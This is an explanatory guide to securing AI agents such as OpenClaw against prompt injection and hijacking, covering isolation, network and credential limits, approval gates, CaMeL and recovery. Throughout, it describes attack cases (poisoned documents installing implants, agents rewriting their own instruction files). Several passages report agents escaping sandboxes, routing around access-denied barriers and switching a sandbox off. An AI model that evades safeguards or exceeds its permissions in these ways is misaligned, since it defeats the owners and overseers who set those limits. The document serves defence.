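If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% over 100 attempts and about 63% over 1,000.

An attacker can make 1,000 attempts by sending one email to 1,000 people whose agents summarise their mail. The 63% is the chance of hijacking at least one of those agents, while each recipient's risk is only 0.1%. A company with 1,000 employees has to worry about the larger figure, because one hijacked agent may be enough for the attacker to reach the rest of its network.

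Real attempts aren't fully independent, because identical emails to identical agents may mostly succeed or fail together, and some tasks are harder to attack than others. VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. The first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% on the eighth. All 200 attempts failed against the same model in a restricted coding environment, so the calculation is a guide to how risk accumulates and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

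Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice an attack, but an attacker who sends only one email to each of many companies gives each company little to detect.

### A separate machine

An agent on its owner's everyday computer can usually read the owner's files and saved logins. Moving the agent to a spare computer, or to a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), puts them out of its reach. An attacker may still install an implant, but the implant starts on a machine with little worth stealing.

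In Zenity's demonstration, this would have kept the Sliver implant away from the employee's own files, but it would not have stopped the poisoned document, the Telegram channel or the implant itself. It would not have helped against the calendar attack on Gemini, which operated the window through Google's servers.

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) says OpenClaw is unsuitable for a standard personal or work computer, and that anyone testing it should use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer. DefectDojo's *Using OpenClaw without getting hacked* considers a container insufficient. Containers share the host operating system's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let a program escape the container. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which gives stronger isolation, though a shared folder or clipboard can undo much of it.

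Agents sometimes look for ways out of a sandbox without any attacker's help. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. Its outputs also showed more suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent would escape from a properly configured virtual machine.

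This separation is less convenient for the owner, who has to copy files across before the agent can work on them. An assistant without access to the family's photographs also can't sort them.

### No route to the local network

An agent on a separate machine on the same network can still contact the printer, the network drive and the router. An agent in a virtual machine often can too, because the virtual machine's usual network settings let it connect to whatever the host can reach. The owner also needs a rule, on the router or a firewall outside the agent's control, that blocks connections to local addresses and allows connections to the internet.

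This rule prevents the first machine from connecting to a neighbouring one. It would have stopped Will Knight's agent from logging in to his Linux computer, even with the key it had found. In a company, the equivalent rule keeps the server that runs an agent's tools away from internal databases and the cloud credential service, so a server-side request forgery flaw in a tool would expose far less.

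An agent behind such a rule can't print, open files on the network drive or control devices that work only over the local network. Each exception the owner makes for one of these jobs also gives an attacker a route. Allowing a connection to a single device is usually safer than putting the agent back on the main network.

### Limits on outgoing connections

A hijacked agent normally gets its orders over outgoing connections, so a company can restrict those connections to an allowlist of approved destinations. The filter that enforces the list can block the download of an implant, the implant's connection to its operator and the upload of stolen files. It has to run outside the agent's machine, or an attacker with enough control of that machine could turn it off.

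An allowlist would have stopped HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, in which the agent downloaded a script and then checked the attacker's server at every heartbeat. It might not have stopped Zenity's first channel, which used the attacker's Telegram bot, because many owners talk to OpenClaw through Telegram and would have it on their list.

Mandiant's testers and the s1ngularity malware both got data out through GitHub, a site that companies with developers usually have to approve. A stricter filter would allow only particular accounts or operations within an approved site. For encrypted traffic, this usually requires a program between the agent and the service that inspects each request. That program adds work to run and becomes a valuable target itself.

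Allowlists suit agents with a narrow job, such as matching invoices to payments, but a research assistant that can open only 20 websites isn't much use. One alternative is to have a separate agent with no private data or powerful tools do the browsing, and let a person decide what to pass on. Passing its findings automatically to a more powerful agent would recreate the problem that Lupinacci and colleagues found when one agent relayed another's orders.

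### Narrow and short-lived credentials

An agent's credential limits what it can do in an account, whoever is directing it. An agent that only summarises mail can have a token that lets it read one mailbox but not send mail, delete mail or change settings. If the token expires after an hour, a stolen copy soon becomes useless. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated account with few permissions and replacing its keys regularly.

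The intrusion at Cline would have been much harder if the keys for its nightly test releases had worked only for those releases. If the GitHub tokens leaked by s1ngularity had expired within an hour, they would have been useless by the next day, though the malware could still have used them immediately.

While an attacker controls an agent, narrow permissions help but short token lifetimes don't, because the agent can ask for a new token whenever the old one expires. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the agents worked with the administrator's rights. If the software had limited them to the rights of whoever wrote the ticket, they couldn't have opened the confidential one.

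Separate accounts take time to set up, and the agent will sometimes fail halfway through a job because it lacks a permission. Administrators then tend to grant a broad permission to clear the error. The likely result is old keys and keys shared among agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate warns about.

### Settings that the agent cannot edit

Zenity and HiddenLayer kept control of OpenClaw by having it change files it would read again. An owner can run the agent under one user account and keep its standing instructions, tool permissions and sandbox rules under another. The operating system then blocks the agent from editing those files, even if injected text has persuaded it to try.

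A restriction that protects the settings file has to cover every way the agent can change it. ClawWorm kept spreading after the researchers limited which commands OpenClaw could run, because the agent could still edit files with a separate tool. A written instruction not to change the settings is even weaker. In an OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" error and looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were mostly low-stakes and involved no attacker.

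Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Forever Security in which a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button in Cursor's built-in browser. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

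Locked settings would have kept HiddenLayer's instructions out of the heartbeat file, but they wouldn't have stopped AgentJacking, in which the agent ran the attacker's package immediately, without storing anything first.

With its instructions locked, the assistant can no longer learn by rewriting them. The owner can partly make up for this by letting it suggest changes in a separate file and copying over the good ones. The facts it stores about its work are harder to lock because it needs to update them constantly. False facts can also steer it, as Wang and colleagues found with the refunds.

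### Approval for a few important changes

People stop reading approval requests when they get dozens a day. An owner can avoid this by requiring approval only for changes that would give someone lasting or wider control, such as a new chat channel, a new scheduled job or an extra permission. Such changes are rare in normal use, so a request should look odd.

Zenity's attack would probably have failed if OpenClaw had asked the employee before connecting an unfamiliar Telegram account. Stopping the later step would have required a different check, because the agent created the scheduled task in Windows, outside OpenClaw's settings.

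Ordinary software should write the approval request and show the actual change, because a hijacked model can describe a new remote channel as routine maintenance. The answer should also arrive by a route that the agent can't use, such as a confirmation on the owner's phone. SafeBreach got past Gemini's check because the assistant accepted an ordinary "yes" for an action the user didn't know about. In Forever Security's demonstration, the developer approved the hidden command with one key. Gal Weizman, who wrote up that research, says the related prompt to trust a project folder gives "zero protection", because developers must accept the prompt to use the tool at all.

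OpenAI tested a less strict version, in which written rules tell the model when to ask the user. The tests used ambiguous office tasks with no hidden instructions. Harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was already low. The model itself decides whether a rule applies, so these figures don't show what would happen after a hijacking.

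An agent that needs its owner's approval while working overnight has to wait until the owner wakes up. When Claude sorted Cline's bug reports automatically, nobody was there to approve its actions, so that workflow should have had fewer tools.

### The Rule of Two

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", proposed in October 2025, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrusted content, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent with all three needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

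The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", which Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* describes as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's rule also counts the ability to make changes, so it covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything out.

A typical OpenClaw assistant that reads its owner's email, knows their affairs and can send messages has all three properties. Its owner could remove one by letting it read mail and draft replies but not send them. Or the owner could let it send messages but read only those from the owner, though an attacker's message might still reach it if the owner forwards something from a friend's hijacked account.

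An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without private data. Cline's bug-sorting workflow is an example. It read the titles of strangers' bug reports and could run commands. A reviewer might have decided it had no sensitive access because it couldn't publish releases, but it shared a cache with a workflow that could. To apply the rule properly, a company has to count what the agent can reach through other systems.

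The rule is voluntary, and Noma's survey of MCP servers and skills suggests that many developers don't follow it. The rule is still a useful first check because a manager can apply it without knowing how the model works.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some designs let an agent read a stranger's document without letting the document control what the agent does. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models with a conventional program between them.

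Suppose a user asks an agent to find the total on an invoice and email it to Ana. The first model receives only this request and writes code for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total. A conventional program runs the code and records where each value came from. Before sending the email, it checks whether its rules allow information from the invoice to go to Ana.

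If the invoice contains an order to send the company's files to an attacker, the second model may be misled, but it can't add a step to the plan. Gemini's orchestrator, by contrast, chose its next step after reading the malicious calendar invitation.

The attacker can still put a false total on the invoice. If the plan takes Ana's address from the invoice, only the rule about recipients can stop the attacker from substituting another address, and CaMeL can't protect users from a bad rule. CaMeL reportedly completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

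That drawback seems modest for well-defined office work, but the design works poorly for some jobs. A coding agent has to read an error message before choosing its next step, and an agent operating a computer chooses each click from what is on the screen. Neither could do its job with a plan fixed in advance, but letting the plan change with each new document gives an attacker some influence again.

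CaMeL's code is a research release, and the main commercial agents don't appear to have adopted the full design. The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their September system cards are mostly training against injections, filters for incoming text, automated review of actions and requests for confirmation. These fit existing products more easily and make bad decisions less likely, but they don't rule them out. A company with a narrow task, such as extracting a date or an amount from a document, can get some of the same benefit as CaMeL by using ordinary code to reject any other output from the model.

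### Telling an attack from normal work

Kaspersky argues that an agent's normal work looks like an intrusion. A coding agent searches the disk, downloads unfamiliar packages, starts command lines and contacts new servers, sometimes at three in the morning. Security software that flags each of these actions will mostly raise false alarms. If the team then exempts the agent from monitoring, an attacker who takes over the agent can act through it unmonitored.

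Microsoft suggests searching for agents that start command lines or download tools, then looking first at those that access stored passwords, install packages or connect to unusual destinations. This would probably work well for an office assistant, which rarely needs to do any of these things, but less well for a coding agent, which does them routinely.

Lasting changes to an agent's setup are easier to interpret than its routine activity. An agent may read thousands of files in a day, but it seldom needs a new chat channel, a new scheduled task or broader access to someone's account. Microsoft advises owners to check the agent's saved instructions for unexpected permanent rules and newly trusted sources. A simple program could compare these files with the previous day's copy and send the owner any differences. It would almost certainly detect Zenity's attack, in which a scheduled task rewrote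 SOUL.md every two minutes.

Schneider recommends logging the text that led to each action. After an attack like AgentJacking, an investigator could use these logs to see that the agent had read an outsider's error report just before it installed a package that neither the developer nor the project had mentioned.

The agent should be able to add to its log but not erase it, since attackers often try to remove evidence, as Cline's intruder did. Copying each entry to another machine straight away would preserve it. But detailed logs may contain private email and passwords, so the company has to protect the logs and decide how long to keep them.

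Detection is also slower than the attack. Rehberger's implant could act within milliseconds of connecting. A log may help a company recover from such an attack, but it won't get the stolen files back.

### Recovering from a compromise

Deleting a conversation removes the hidden text in it, but the agent may already have made changes elsewhere, and each of those has to be fixed where it was made.

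| What the owner does | What it removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | The attacker's text in that session | Altered memory, instructions and settings |
| Uninstalls the agent | The attacker's control through that agent | Scheduled tasks, implants and stolen keys |
| Wipes and reinstalls the computer | Malware and scheduled tasks on it | Stolen keys, changed online accounts and other compromised devices |
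| Replaces keys and ends signed-in sessions | Access through the old copies | An implant that can steal the new ones, or accounts the attacker created |

The owner should first disconnect the affected machine, then cancel its keys and sessions from a clean device, since the attacker may capture any new password typed on a computer with an implant. Before wiping the machine, a company should copy the logs and the agent's files, because they may show which accounts the agent used and which other machines need checking.

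Cancelling a key isn't finished until someone has confirmed that it no longer works. Cline thought it had replaced all its keys, but the intruder still had one that worked.

Online accounts need to be inspected separately, because wiping the computer doesn't undo changes made to them. A hijacked agent may have forwarded mail, created an administrator or authorised another application. Microsoft lists new application permissions, scheduled runs and tools with permanent approval among the ways an attacker can stay in control. For assistants such as Gemini, the owner also has to check the memories saved to their account.

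Microsoft notes that the owner of an OpenClaw agent can back up its workspace without its credentials, which makes the agent quick to rebuild. The workspace also holds instruction files such as SOUL.md, so restoring a backup made after the attack may restore the attacker's instructions. The owner should restore a copy made before the compromise, or start with new files and copy back only what they have read. If nobody knows when the attack began, starting with new files is safer.

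Microsoft recommends reinstalling regularly and rebuilding immediately if the agent behaves strangely. This is easy if the agent runs on a disposable machine and has its own accounts. If it uses the owner's main computer and email account, the owner has to rebuild much of their digital life and may be tempted to just delete the chat instead.

### Advice for a household

Sophos thinks people can run OpenClaw safely only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data, and Microsoft gives similar advice. Many people want an assistant because it can handle their email and calendar, so a household that follows this advice strictly may find little use for one.

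A practical middle ground is a spare computer, cut off from the family's other devices, with accounts used only by the agent. DefectDojo suggests either a virtual machine or a separate computer on the guest network. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates the isolation of a Mac mini or Raspberry Pi as only medium. As the household example showed, the protection depends on whether the guest network actually separates devices and on what the agent can control through its online accounts.

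The family could give the agent its own email address, forward only the messages it needs, and share a single calendar with it. They could keep bank accounts, the main mailbox and the password manager out of its reach. Blocking access to the main mailbox probably protects them more than any setting inside the agent, because password resets for most other accounts arrive there. The family should also keep one backup disconnected so that a hijacked computer can't encrypt it.

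If an assistant runs in a company's data centre, as Gemini does, the user has no machine at home to isolate but can still disconnect devices the assistant doesn't need to control. For example, someone who only asks about the weather doesn't need to let the assistant open the windows. The user can also restrict who can add events to the calendar.

Choosing one of the more resistant models also helps. Owners should check which model handles scheduled jobs, because a cheaper one may be processing the riskiest material unsupervised.

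### Advice for a company

A company first has to find its agents, since employees may have installed some without asking. Microsoft recommends listing where OpenClaw runs, which accounts each copy uses and which inputs can influence its tools. The inputs take the most thought to list. Cline would have had to list the title of a bug report, and ServiceNow's customers would have had to list any ticket that an outsider can file.

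The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example suggests letting an agent that reads suppliers' documents prepare payments, and having a different system, with rules the agent can't change, approve them. The company should give each agent its own account so that it can shut down one agent without locking out an employee or stopping other agents.

NIST observes that perimeter defences do little once an intruder is inside, and this applies to agents too. Internal servers should check every agent's identity and permissions, even when the request comes from inside the network. These checks also limit an attacker who got in with a stolen password, so they are worth paying for even if hijacked agents turn out to be rare.

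Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a case study on OpenClaw that draws on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Grab and Tencent. It warns that OpenClaw has few built-in security controls and that users must be ready to add their own. Companies can generally do this more easily than families because they can require approved versions of skills, filter outgoing traffic centrally and pay someone to read the logs.

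They also have more to disconnect in an emergency. A company should practise cancelling an agent's access, using a real list of keys and having someone check afterwards that the old ones no longer work. David C, writing for the NCSC, advises assuming that some injections will get through, which implies at least this much preparation. The company also needs to find out during the practice whether cancelling the agent's access would stop payroll.
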